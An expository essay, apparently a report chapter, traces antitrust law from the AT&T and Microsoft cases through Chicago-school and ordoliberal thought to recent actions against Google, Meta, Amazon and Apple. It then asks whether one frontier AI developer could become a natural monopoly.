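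Microsoft became the next target when the Justice Department and a group of states sued it in May 1998. By the late 1990s its Windows system ran on more than 90 per cent of personal computers. Programmers wrote for Windows because customers used it, and since most programs then needed Windows, customers kept buying it. Netscape's web browser threatened this position because programmers could have written for the browser instead of for Windows. Microsoft had used its contracts with computer makers and internet providers to keep Netscape off most new machines.

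In June 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its monopoly, but it reversed the break-up order, partly because the judge had held no hearing on the remedy and had secretly given interviews about the case. Before any break-up, the court also wanted clearer proof that the misconduct had helped to preserve the monopoly, and it noted that a firm that grew as a single business is harder to split than one that grew by mergers. A frontier developer could use both of these arguments against a break-up. The government then settled for conduct rules that required Microsoft to let computer makers promote rival software and to disclose how other programs could work with Windows.

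| Case | Filed | Outcome | Time taken | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | January 1949 | Settled in January 1956 | 7 years | Free licences for existing patents; AT&T confined to telecommunications |
| IBM | January 1969 | Dropped in January 1982 | 13 years | No court order, but IBM began to sell software separately |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Settled in January 1982; split in January 1984 | 9 years | Local networks separated from equipment and long-distance calls |
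| Microsoft | May 1998 | Break-up reversed in June 2001; conduct rules approved in November 2002 | 4½ years | Limits on contracts and a duty to disclose technical information |

Even the Microsoft case took longer than the four years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the end of 2026. At that pace, a court would be ruling on models the developer had long since replaced.

### Proposals to act against size alone

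Some reformers thought the government should not have to prove misconduct. President Johnson appointed a task force led by Phil Neal, dean of the University of Chicago's law school. It reported in July 1968, but the report became public only the next year, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted it. Most members accepted the leading economic theory of the time, that a market's structure largely determines how firms behave and how well they serve customers. If this was right, the government could fix bad results by changing the structure.

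The task force proposed a Concentrated Industries Act. It would have applied to large markets in which four or fewer firms had held at least 70 per cent of sales for most of a decade. A special court could have reduced each leading firm's share to no more than 12 per cent, so such a market would have needed at least nine firms. Baxter, a member of the task force, supported the idea but later gave it up. Another member, the Yale law professor Robert Bork, dissented.

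Senator Philip Hart's Industrial Reorganization Act of 1973 went further. It presumed that a company had monopoly power if its profits stayed above 15 per cent of its net worth for five years, if its industry had no real price competition for three years, or if four or fewer firms had half of a market's sales. The company could avoid a break-up by showing that its power came only from valid patents or that a split would lose substantial savings from size. These defences would have protected many firms that had won on merit, but the firms would have had to prove them. The law professor Henry Manne opposed the bill before the Senate in 1974. According to the introduction to his *Testimony on the Proposed Industrial Reorganization Act of 1973*, the central belief behind the bill was that monopoly power threatens freedom and prosperity however a firm obtained it.

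In 1978 the Harvard law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed, more narrowly, that the government should be able to seek a break-up or other court order, but not fines or damages, against a firm with large and lasting monopoly power without proving bad conduct. They reasoned that this would not punish success, because it would only end a situation that harmed the public. A national commission seriously considered the idea in 1979. A critic of its report, in an article now on the Cato Institute's website, mocked "no-fault" monopoly as another way to attack the problem, "whatever the problem may be".

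Congress passed none of these proposals. Business opposed them, and foreign competitors were already taking customers from American steel and car companies. The economic theory behind them was also losing support. In 1973 the economist Harold Demsetz argued that if concentration kept prices high, small firms in concentrated industries should earn high profits too. He found that mainly the large firms did, and concluded that they had grown because they made better products or had lower costs. This was a strong objection to the assumption that concentration raises prices, but it did not address the concerns of Louis Brandeis and Walter Eucken, who feared dependence on powerful firms, even efficient ones.

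### Consumer welfare and the fear of condemning good conduct

Eucken spoke at the 1947 meeting of liberal scholars and deeply impressed two young Chicago economists, George Stigler and Milton Friedman, according to ProMarket. In the early 1950s, Stigler still wanted to break up large companies. Over the next two decades, he and other Chicago scholars came to think that most concentration reflected efficiency and that new competitors would erode most monopolies.

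Bork turned these ideas into a legal programme in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He argued that antitrust had protected inefficient firms at the expense of their customers. In his view, judges should pursue only "consumer welfare", because they had no principled way to weigh lower prices against the survival of small shops or the dispersal of power. He also claimed that Congress had intended this in 1890, which is hard to reconcile with Senator John Sherman's speeches about kings and industrial liberty. Bork still wanted to ban price-fixing and very large mergers between competitors.

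Bork used "consumer welfare" to mean the combined gain to buyers and sellers. Suppose two competitors merge. Their cost falls from $10 to $8 a unit, but the price rises from $10 to $11 and sales fall from 100 units to 90. Buyers pay an extra $90 for the 90 units they still buy and lose about $5 of benefit from the 10 they give up. The merged firm earns a profit of $270. Bork would count a net gain of $175 and allow the merger, even though every buyer is worse off. Courts and agencies mostly took the phrase more literally and asked whether customers would pay more or get less.

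The new standard changed merger control quickly. According to Comanor (2020), officials largely followed the Justice Department's 1968 guidelines through the 1970s. Under those guidelines, the department ordinarily challenged a merger between two firms that each had 4 per cent of a highly concentrated market. Baxter's 1982 guidelines used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index instead, and the same merger adds only 32 points to that index, too few to cause concern. Companies could apply the new method in advance and economists could test it, but the agencies lost the power to stop a trend towards concentration early, a power Congress had wanted them to have in 1950.

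Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who later became a judge, made a second argument in 1984. He said judges should prefer to acquit in doubtful cases because wrongly condemning a useful practice does more lasting harm than wrongly acquitting a monopolist. He reasoned that a monopolist's high prices attract competitors and the harm eventually fades, while every firm has to avoid a condemned practice until a court changes the rule.

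AT&T's history is a counterexample to the first half of this argument, because the company kept control of the equipment market for almost three decades after the weak settlement of 1956. Easterbrook could reply that regulation had protected AT&T. But a monopolist can also protect itself by controlling something every newcomer needs, in which case high prices do not attract effective competitors.

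The Supreme Court adopted much of this caution in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Verizon descended from two of the regional telephone companies created in 1984, and a 1996 law required it to share its local network with rivals. A customer of one rival complained that Verizon had filled its competitors' orders badly. The Court held that this did not violate the Sherman Act. It described charging monopoly prices as "an important element of the free-market system", because the hope of such prices encourages firms to innovate. It also warned that a duty to share could discourage investment, that judges are poorly placed to set the terms of sharing, and that mistaken condemnations are harmful. The Court left only a narrow exception, mainly for firms that stop dealing with a rival they had previously dealt with voluntarily.

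After *Trinko*, a competitor that demanded access to a frontier developer's best model would be unlikely to get it through antitrust law if the developer had never sold access to that model. The consumer welfare standard would also do little to restrain a developer that used the model only internally, because there would be no price to raise.

### Pitofsky's defence of political purposes

Robert Pitofsky, a law professor who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, answered the Chicago school in "The Political Content of Antitrust" (1979). He thought it was bad history, bad policy and bad law to leave political values out of antitrust. He feared that very concentrated industries would put antidemocratic pressure on government, and that private decisions by a few would determine the welfare of everyone else. He also expected that if a handful of giant firms ran the economy, the state would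 have to supervise them closely, because the failure of any one would be a public disaster.

Pitofsky accepted much of the economists' criticism. He did not want to protect small firms from more efficient rivals, and he doubted that judges could measure a company's political influence. He wanted lawmakers and agencies to consider political dangers when they wrote general rules, for example by setting stricter limits on mergers between very large companies. Courts would then only have to apply those limits.

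This largely answers Bork's complaint that political aims leave judges without a standard, since judges can apply a market-share limit just as easily whether it is meant to keep prices down or to protect democracy. But Pitofsky's method works best for mergers. A general limit on how large a company may grow by its own efforts would resemble Senator Hart's bill and face the same objection, that it penalises success.

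### German doubts and European economics

Some Germans also doubted that the state should act against firms because of their size. ProMarket notes that as world trade reopened after the war, foreign competition restrained German companies and the ordoliberal programme lost some of its urgency. Friedrich Hayek, who moved to Freiburg, the home of ordoliberalism, in 1962, also criticised the programme. He thought a monopoly was harmless if the firm served customers better than anyone else could. He objected to a monopolist's power to keep others from doing better, for instance by cutting prices only for a newcomer's customers. But he distrusted officials with wide discretion, and preferred to make restrictive agreements unenforceable and let injured competitors sue.

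Erich Hoppmann, who became a professor in Freiburg in 1968, developed this into a theory of competition as freedom. The economist Erhard Kantzenbach wanted the state to encourage markets with a moderate number of large firms, where he expected the most innovation. Hoppmann replied that nobody can know in advance which market structure will produce the best results. He argued that the law should prohibit conduct that restricts others' freedom to compete, and that the state should accept whatever results from that competition.

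A dispute over medicine prices supported Hoppmann's scepticism about official prices. In 1974 the Federal Cartel Office ordered the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche to cut its German price for the sedative Valium by 40 per cent. The case resembled Eucken's example of a monopoly on a medicine. The office did not know what a competitive price would be, so it relied on the price of a much smaller Dutch seller. A Berlin court reduced the cut. In 1980 Germany's highest civil court cancelled the order, and the office had still not established what the drug should have cost.

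European judges were more willing to prohibit conduct. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled against the same company for giving discounts to customers who bought all or most of their vitamins from it. Franz Böhm had listed such loyalty rebates among the practices that keep rivals from reaching customers. The Court essentially had to establish only that the firm was dominant and how the rebate worked.

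Economists complained that this rule could ban discounts that left customers better off. In 2002 a European court overturned three of the European Commission's merger prohibitions, partly because the Commission's economic analysis was poor. Mario Monti, an economist who was then the competition commissioner, appointed a chief economist, and the Commission began what it called a *more economic approach*. Officials were to examine how a practice affected consumers instead of judging it mainly by its form.

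The Commission's 2009 guidance shows how this worked for rebates. Suppose a customer needs 100 units and must buy at least 70 from the dominant firm, because no one else can supply them. The price is €10 a unit, with a 10 per cent discount if the customer buys all 100 there. The whole order then costs €900. If the customer buys only 70 units from the dominant firm, it loses the discount and pays €700. A rival can therefore charge at most €200 for the other 30 units, or €6.67 each. If the dominant firm's cost is €7 a unit, even an equally efficient rival would lose money, and the Commission might intervene. If the cost is €6 a unit, the Commission would normally not intervene.

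This method separates some harmful rebates from ordinary bargains better than the old rule, but it requires reliable figures for costs and for the part of demand that rivals can compete for. Companies can argue about both for years. In 2016, the chip maker Intel was still contesting a €1.06 billion fine from 2009. The test can also miss rebates that exclude newcomers, because newcomers often start with higher costs and become efficient only after they win customers. Böhm's rule would have protected a new AI company from such a rebate before the company reached the leader's scale.

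*Regulating Tech Titans* (Massarotto, 2026) treats the American economic approach as the opposite of the ordoliberal one. The two contrast clearly in their origins, but the Commission's reforms brought them much closer in practice. One important difference remained in 2016, the European ban on unfairly high prices. In a 1978 case about bananas, the Court of Justice confirmed that a price is abusive if it bears no reasonable relation to the product's economic value, but it ruled against the Commission on pricing because the Commission had not properly examined the seller's costs. The Commission rarely brought such cases afterwards.

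## The revival against digital platforms, 2017 to 2026

### Khan on Amazon's low prices

In January 2017 Lina Khan, a Yale law student, published "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox". The title recalled Robert Bork's book arguing that antitrust should pursue only consumer welfare. Amazon did well by that standard, since it sold cheaply and for years reported little or no profit. Khan argued that it was still gaining the power to set terms for other businesses, and that a court that watched only prices would notice that power too late.

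Khan first argued that the American test for predatory pricing was outdated for a company whose investors would fund losses for years in return for growth. Since 1993, anyone who sues a company for predatory pricing has had to show that it sold below cost and was likely to recoup its losses later by charging more. One of her examples was Quidsi, an online nappy seller. After Quidsi turned down an offer from Amazon, Amazon cut its own nappy prices by up to 30 per cent. Quidsi's managers calculated that Amazon would lose $100 million on nappies in three months, and they sold the company to Amazon in 2010. To recoup $100 million on nappies in two years, a shop that sold 100 million packs a year would have to add 50 cents to each pack, which a court might notice. If the shop instead added one cent to each of ten billion other items, it would recoup the same amount and probably nobody would notice.

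Khan's second argument was that independent sellers depend on Amazon even though it competes with them. Amazon runs the marketplace and also sells there itself, so it can see which of their products sell well and copy them. The sellers stay because the customers are there. Khan proposed two possible solutions. The law could presume that a dominant platform's below-cost prices are illegal and stop platforms from competing with the businesses that depend on them. Or it could treat Amazon like a railway, with a duty to serve all sellers on equal terms.

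The strongest criticism of Khan is that customers benefit from low prices now, while the later harm is only a prediction. In Quidsi's case the prediction looks doubtful, because Amazon closed the business in 2017 and said it had been unable to make it profitable. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) adds that digital platforms have generally lowered prices, and that leading firms can lose their position quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after Apple released the iPhone. Some of Barnett's examples are weaker. He notes that the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71 per cent in 2014–15 to 32 per cent in 2022, but in the same surveys Instagram, which the same company owns, rose from 52 to 62 per cent. His criticism also does little to answer Khan's second argument, because a seller who depends on Amazon today gains little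 from a rival that may appear in ten years.

Khan chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, and the agency sued Amazon in September 2023. It alleged mainly that Amazon kept prices high across the internet by punishing sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere, and it did not accuse Amazon of predatory pricing. Even under Khan, the FTC chose a case that a judge could decide by the consumer welfare standard.

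### Wu and the political case against bigness

The law professor Tim Wu made a broader argument in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), which takes its title from Louis Brandeis. He argued that concentrated wealth causes hardship and resentment that extremist politicians can exploit, and that officials had stopped enforcing the laws meant to prevent this. By his count, Facebook had made 67 unchallenged acquisitions, Amazon 91 and Google 214. He wanted stricter merger control and more break-ups, and he wanted judges to ask whether conduct promotes or suppresses competition instead of trying to measure consumer welfare.

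Wu's test has the weakness that Bork saw in earlier ones. Customers would call a deep discount competition, rivals would call it suppression, and the test gives a judge no basis for choosing between them. The link between concentration and extremism is also uncertain, even for Germany in the 1930s. The economist Carl Shapiro objects that antitrust was never meant for problems such as hate speech and false news. If Facebook were split into three companies, all three might profit from angry users.

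Makris and Lubinski strengthen the political argument by focusing on what platforms do more than on how large they are. When Mayor Bill de Blasio of New York proposed a cap on the number of Uber cars, Uber added a button to its app that let customers send the city an objection. In early 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, stopped recommending political posts to most users unless they asked for them. Any company can lobby, but few can decide how much political news millions of people see. Makris and Lubinski accept that large platforms also innovate, and they don't want officials to sacrifice that innovation for "speculative or weakly evidenced democratic gains".

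### Ordoliberals and the digital giants

Manuel Wörsdörfer, a scholar of business ethics, compared the technology companies to the banks of the 2008 financial crisis. Both had become so important that a government could hardly let them fail, and both could use this to win favours. He wanted to combine Walter Eucken's principles with European competition law, and suggested that in the United States a better-equipped FTC could do the work of Eucken's monopoly office.

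Eucken's ideal of many small sellers is hard to apply to networks, because networks are more useful when they are large. A messaging service with 100 users connects 4,950 possible pairs of people. If the state split it into ten services with 10 users each, only 450 pairs could still talk, and customers would lose most of what they came for. The state can avoid this loss by making the ten services carry one another's messages, which restores all 4,950 pairs. This is an access remedy, and it fits Eucken's principle of open markets better than his ideal of complete competition.

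In *Taming Giants*, Küsters and Oakes (2021) concentrated on data. They argued that free services benefit customers at first but reduce their choice later, because they let a platform collect data that no later competitor can match. They cited research in which a mediocre algorithm trained on 100 million words beat the best algorithm trained on one million. They concluded that the largest platforms' data is an *essential facility*, the legal term for something rivals need and cannot duplicate, and that the law should make the platforms share it. They also wanted wider use of structural remedies and outright prohibitions.

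The best evidence against their argument came a year later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT without access to Google's search records or Facebook's profiles and quickly became a serious competitor to both companies. The argument still partly holds for search, where records of what people click on help rank results. Küsters and Oakes also concede that nobody can know whether a more decentralised digital economy would have innovated more. They add that an official who weighs the benefits of size against privacy or democracy may simply apply personal opinions, which ordoliberals had wanted rules to prevent.

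### Section 19a: designation, then prohibitions

Germany was the first to turn such ideas into law. Since January 2021, section 19a of its competition statute has let the Federal Cartel Office act against a large digital company in two steps.

In the first step, the office decides whether the company is of "paramount significance for competition across markets". It considers the company's dominance in particular markets, its financial resources, its data, the links between its businesses, and how much other companies depend on it to reach their customers. It does not have to find misconduct. A designation lasts five years from the date it becomes final.

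In the second step, the office may prohibit the company from engaging in practices on a statutory list. These include ranking its own products above those of competitors, combining users' data from different services without giving users a real choice, and making it hard to move data elsewhere. The office doesn't have to prove that a practice has harmed competition. The company may justify the practice, but must prove the facts it relies on. Appeals go straight to the Federal Court of Justice, skipping a stage that often took years.

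The office designated Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft between December 2021 and September 2024. The court confirmed Amazon's designation in April 2024 and Apple's in March 2025, almost four years after the office opened its case against Apple. Google settled in 2023 by promising to give users more control over how it combines their data. In February 2026 the office used section 19a and the ordinary rules on abuse to stop Amazon from hiding independent sellers' offers that Amazon considered too expensive. It also ordered Amazon to give up about €59 million.

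Section 19a comes close to the monopoly office Eucken proposed, which would have supervised dominant companies however they had gained their position. Most of the practices it lists are what Franz Böhm called impediment competition. German politicians were aware of this inheritance, and in 2022 the economics ministry called for a renaissance of ordoliberalism. In 2023 parliament gave the Cartel Office a power that the 1957 statute had left out. After a sector inquiry, the office may now, as a last resort and without proving an abuse, make a dominant company sell parts of its business.

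### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which took effect in stages from November 2022, goes further because its duties apply automatically. It covers "gatekeepers" that run *core platform services*, such as search engines, app stores, social networks and operating systems. The Commission, the EU's executive, presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three tests:

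1. It has had revenue of at least €7.5 billion in Europe in each of the past three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the past year, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
2. The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
3. It has had that many users in each of the past three years.

The company has two months to report that it meets these thresholds, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can argue that the numbers are misleading. Apple did so successfully for iMessage, but ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed. After an investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the thresholds. If a developer kept its best model for internal use, that model would have no users to count toward the thresholds.

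A gatekeeper then has six months to comply with about twenty duties, some of which put ordoliberal principles into detailed rules:

| Duty | Ordoliberal idea |
|---|---|
| Do not rank your own products above those of rivals | Böhm's ban on impeding competitors |
| Let users remove apps and install other app stores | Open markets |
| Let businesses offer customers better terms elsewhere | Freedom of contract for those who depend on the platform |
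| Give rival search engines data on fair terms | Access for everyone, as Eucken proposed for patents |

Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or 20 per cent for a repeated violation. After three violations in eight years, it can impose a structural remedy. Küsters told the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory that the Act was a step towards an ordoliberal theory of harm because its goals are fairness and open markets rather than efficiency. But Eucken might have disliked having the Commission enforce it, because the Commission also negotiates trade agreements and proposes laws, and so has more reasons to compromise than an independent monopoly office would.

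The Commission named its first six gatekeepers in September 2023, and their duties began in March 2024. In April 2025 it issued the first fines under the Act, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Apple had restricted how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers outside its store, and Meta had made users either let it combine their data or pay a monthly fee. Each fine was less than 0.2 per cent of the company's yearly revenue. Both companies appealed, but they also changed their terms, Apple in 2025 and Meta from January 2026. The Act's other effects are harder to judge. For example, Apple has withheld some features from European customers, such as controlling an iPhone from a Mac, and blames the Act.

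Barnett compares early intervention in AI markets to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. The comparison fits a break-up better than it fits these duties, which are more like a speed limit that applies before any accident and slows some careful drivers. The harder problem is choosing the right limits in advance. Lawmakers drew many of the Act's duties from past cases against the same few companies, so the rules may fit the last generation of platforms best.

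### Google's search monopoly

In the United States, the government had to use the Sherman Act of 1890, under which the Justice Department and eleven states sued Google on 20 October 2020. Google handled about 90 per cent of American searches, and in 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to companies such as Apple and Samsung, mostly to be the default search engine. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that these exclusive contracts had unlawfully protected Google's monopoly. He accepted that Google had the best search engine but found that the contracts had denied its rivals the users they needed to improve.

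The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its web browser, Chrome, but he refused on 2 September 2025. He applied the strict standard of proof from the Microsoft judgment of 2001 and found that Google had not used Chrome to impose the unlawful contracts. He barred exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors for six years. He still let Google pay to be the default search engine, because phone makers and smaller browsers relied on the money.

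Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued, and it was a side issue at the 2023 trial. By 2025 millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google, and investors were giving AI companies enough money to compete with Google. Mehta thought this called for humility about reshaping the market. It also led him to extend the ban on exclusive deals to Google's AI assistant, so that the company could not repeat the strategy with a new product. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that Google has since grown stronger through AI, contrary to what Mehta expected. Investors seem to agree. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained 45 per cent in value in the year after the ruling, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's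 digital ads business* (2026).

Both sides appealed. Google mainly argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The states want a ban on payments for default placement. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that without a ban, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The appeals were still pending in early December 2026, and the two sides had asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They were also still arguing over how to carry out Mehta's order more than a year after he decided on it, which is a common problem with access remedies.

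### Google's advertising exchange

The Justice Department's second case against Google concerned the auctions that fill advertising space on a web page as it loads. A publisher offers the space through a program called an ad server, and advertisers bid for it on an exchange. Google owned the leading ad server and the leading exchange. The department sued in January 2023. On 17 April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had unlawfully tied its exchange to its ad server by requiring publishers who wanted bids from Google's advertisers to use both.

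On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to order a sale, although this had looked like a good case for a break-up. As with AT&T's local telephone lines, the government could point to a specific business that Google used to favour another one. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes Brinkema as calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed". According to Montoya, who criticises the decision, Brinkema reasoned that a separation would be complex, that the government had no committed buyer, and that rules on access could achieve the same result. Brinkema also thought AI might threaten the growth of this kind of advertising, though less directly than it threatened search.

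Google must now let rival exchanges and ad servers work with its own on equal terms. The order lasts six years, although the government wanted fifteen. Government lawyers had warned that Google could still adjust its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", and Brinkema heard evidence that Google had replaced abandoned practices with new ones. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology in 2025. Unlike Brinkema, it considers that only a sale would solve the problem, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

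By October 2026 Google was appealing, and publishers suing it for damages were trying to stop it from delaying their own trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The Justice Department had not ruled out appealing the refusal to order a sale.

### Meta in Washington and in Germany

The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, on 9 December 2020 to undo the company's acquisitions of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, both of which the FTC had let through. To show that Meta was a monopolist, the FTC defined a market for sharing with friends and family that left out TikTok and YouTube.

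Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove a current monopoly, whatever Meta's position had been ten years before. By then, friends' posts took up only 17 per cent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 per cent of the time they spent on Instagram. Most of the rest went to videos from strangers, much like those on TikTok. When TikTok went offline in India, its users moved to Meta's apps in large numbers, which suggested that the services were substitutes. The FTC has appealed and, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026), was still pressing the court to reinstate the case in October 2026.

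Germany's Federal Cartel Office used a different theory against the same company. In February 2019 it prohibited Facebook from combining users' data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other websites without their voluntary consent. The service was free, so the harm lay in the terms rather than the price. People who wanted a social network had to accept those terms because they had no alternative to Facebook. Eucken had described the same problem with the standard contracts of the 1920s.

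A Düsseldorf court suspended the order within months. The Federal Court of Justice restored it in June 2020, reasoning that Facebook gave users no choice between more and less data collection. In July 2023 the European Court of Justice confirmed that a competition authority may consider data protection law when it decides whether a company has abused its dominance. Meta withdrew its appeal in October 2024, so the order is now final.

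### Delay, caution and changing markets

| Case | Investigation or suit began | Ruling on the conduct | Remedy | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | October 2020 | Unlawful, August 2024 | Data sharing; no break-up | Both sides appealing |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | Unlawful, April 2025 | Equal access for rivals; no break-up | Google appealing |
| Meta acquisitions | December 2020 | No monopoly proved, November 2025 | None | FTC appealing |
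| Facebook data (Germany) | March 2016 | Unlawful, February 2019 | Consent before data are combined | Final since October 2024 |

The German case took eight and a half years, even though the authority won. The American cases were no faster than those against AT&T and Microsoft once appeals are counted. Section 19a and the Digital Markets Act avoid much of this delay, but lawmakers needed time to write them. The first fines under the Act came more than four years after the Commission proposed it.

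American enforcers have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out. The judges' reasons differed each time, but in both Google cases they chose a conduct order that a court could later adjust over a sale that it could not reverse. That preference is sensible when a judge is unsure about the future, but it also makes a break-up less likely the faster a market changes.

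A slow case can help a dominant company because new competitors may appear before the judge decides whether it has a monopoly, as TikTok did in Meta's case, or before the judge chooses a remedy, as ChatGPT did in Google's. If the competitors are strong, a break-up is less necessary, and Boasberg's ruling is hard to fault on this point. But a court may mistake new competition for a lasting change when the old leader is about to win the new market too. A lawsuit against an AI developer would face this uncertainty from the start, because the products would change several times before the trial.

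### Does prosecution itself change conduct?

Defenders of these lawsuits reply that a case can change a company without a break-up, and long before the final ruling. IBM, for example, decided in 1969 to sell software separately, and Google made similar concessions. The Department of Justice (2026) says that Google's executives repeatedly offered new pledges while testifying about advertising remedies. After the hearing the company offered more, including a promise that its main tool for advertisers would not discriminate when bidding. In the search case, Google told phone makers shortly before the 2025 hearing that they were free to install rival AI services. Meta gave German users more control over their data more than a year before it dropped its appeal.

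These changes were real, and some helped competitors sooner than a judgment would have. But the Justice Department was describing its own success, and Google made most of its offers after losing on liability, when it had good reason to propose mild remedies before the judge chose harsher ones. Montoya notes that the final terms were mostly uncontroversial ideas from both sides, and that Brinkema rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation by Google.

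The threat of a lawsuit also affects only conduct that a court might condemn. Google had exclusive contracts it could give up, but a developer that led through research alone would have much less to give up. Such a company would still have duties under the Digital Markets Act if enough people used its services, but those duties would change how it treated customers and rivals without reducing its lead.

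## Whether one AI developer could pull ahead of all others, 2023 to 2026

### Why one developer could be cheaper than two

Training a frontier model is expensive but running it is cheap, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains customers. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and then 10 cents in chips and electricity for each task it does. The table compares a single developer with two that each train a model and split the market equally:

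| Tasks in the whole market | Cost per task, one developer | Cost per task, two developers | Extra cost of having two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1.10 | $2.10 | 91% |
| 10 billion | $0.20 | $0.30 | 50% |
| 100 billion | $0.11 | $0.12 | 9% |

Economists call a market a *natural monopoly* when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. All three rows fit this definition. Two developers with identical models would also struggle to coexist. Each would cut its price to win customers until the price approached 10 cents, at which neither could recover its $1 billion.

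In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) applied this reasoning to the most capable models and found a strong tendency towards natural monopoly. They also thought the first companies in the market would keep an advantage, and newcomers would lack chips, data and skilled staff. They expected intense competition only among models behind the frontier. Since the models could be useful in almost every job, the winner might dominate much more than one industry, especially if it took over the businesses that used its models.

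When Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023, OpenAI was the clear leader with GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic were trying to catch up. Three years later, a handful of companies still make the best models, as Vipra and Korinek expected, but Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI. OpenAI's early lead evidently gave it less of an advantage than they thought.

### The case against natural monopoly

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a Minnesota Law Review essay, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply to legal scholars who want the government to regulate AI developers before one becomes impossible to challenge. Their argument relies on three features of the industry.

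The first is how quickly others catch up. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. At the end of 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model, V3, and reported that it cost just over $5 million to train. This figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib argue that anyone can now repeat the result for about that sum.

Better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of capability about every eight months. This alone would not help a newcomer much, since matching a $1 billion model six months later would still cost about $595 million. But extra computing power also brings diminishing gains. If a tenfold increase in computing removes a tenth of a model's errors, a model built with a tenth as much makes only about 11 per cent more errors, which many customers would accept for a much lower price.

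The second feature is how developers improve their models. Goldstein and Salib argue that most progress now comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Developers therefore need well-designed practice problems more than records of what users typed. Goldstein and Salib are replying to scholars who expected AI models, like social networks, to benefit from having many users, whose data would improve the models. User data could matter again if models have to learn practical jobs, such as an electrician's, by directing people at work.

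Goldstein and Salib think a little market power is useful. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that companies innovate most when competition is strong enough to push them but still leaves them a reward. A developer that can charge high prices for six months before others catch up may be close to that balance. Joseph Schumpeter objected to Walter Eucken's ideal of complete competition on similar grounds.

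Goldstein and Salib add that customers like different models for different work and may pay for several. They also argue that training costs are small compared with the market, as in the bottom row of the table. By their rough figures, OpenAI could spend $1 billion on training a model and $5 billion on running it, and take in $13 billion in 2025. These figures understate the cost of competing, because a developer has to keep training new models to stay at the frontier and pays for many experiments that fail. The leading developers were still losing money overall when the essay appeared, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mainly to investment in research and growth.

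Goldstein and Salib also imagine 2045 if competition lasts. World output has grown to $672 trillion. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, together about 6 per cent of world output, but competition holds their profits to 1 per cent of sales. None of the four has market power, so a court applying the consumer welfare standard would find nothing to correct. Yet Goldstein and Salib describe such companies as immensely powerful, and Louis Brandeis would have agreed.

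FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is also relaxed about the market for models. In August 2026 he called competition among developers "pretty ferocious", citing almost weekly releases and the falling cost of building a competitive model (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). He declined to say how many developers would be enough. He worried more that monopolists in chips, energy and construction might squeeze developers, or that a company might buy control of something they all need. Nvidia's 83 per cent share of the AI chip market supports his concern about chips. However, a shortage of chips or power can also reduce competition among models, because the richest developers can reserve supplies years ahead.

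### The market in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on an index of general capability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In November, the company had ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall. Google is the third large developer at the frontier.

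Nobody has a reliable figure for each developer's share of use. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Google reported more than 1 billion monthly users of its Gemini app in October, but many people use both.

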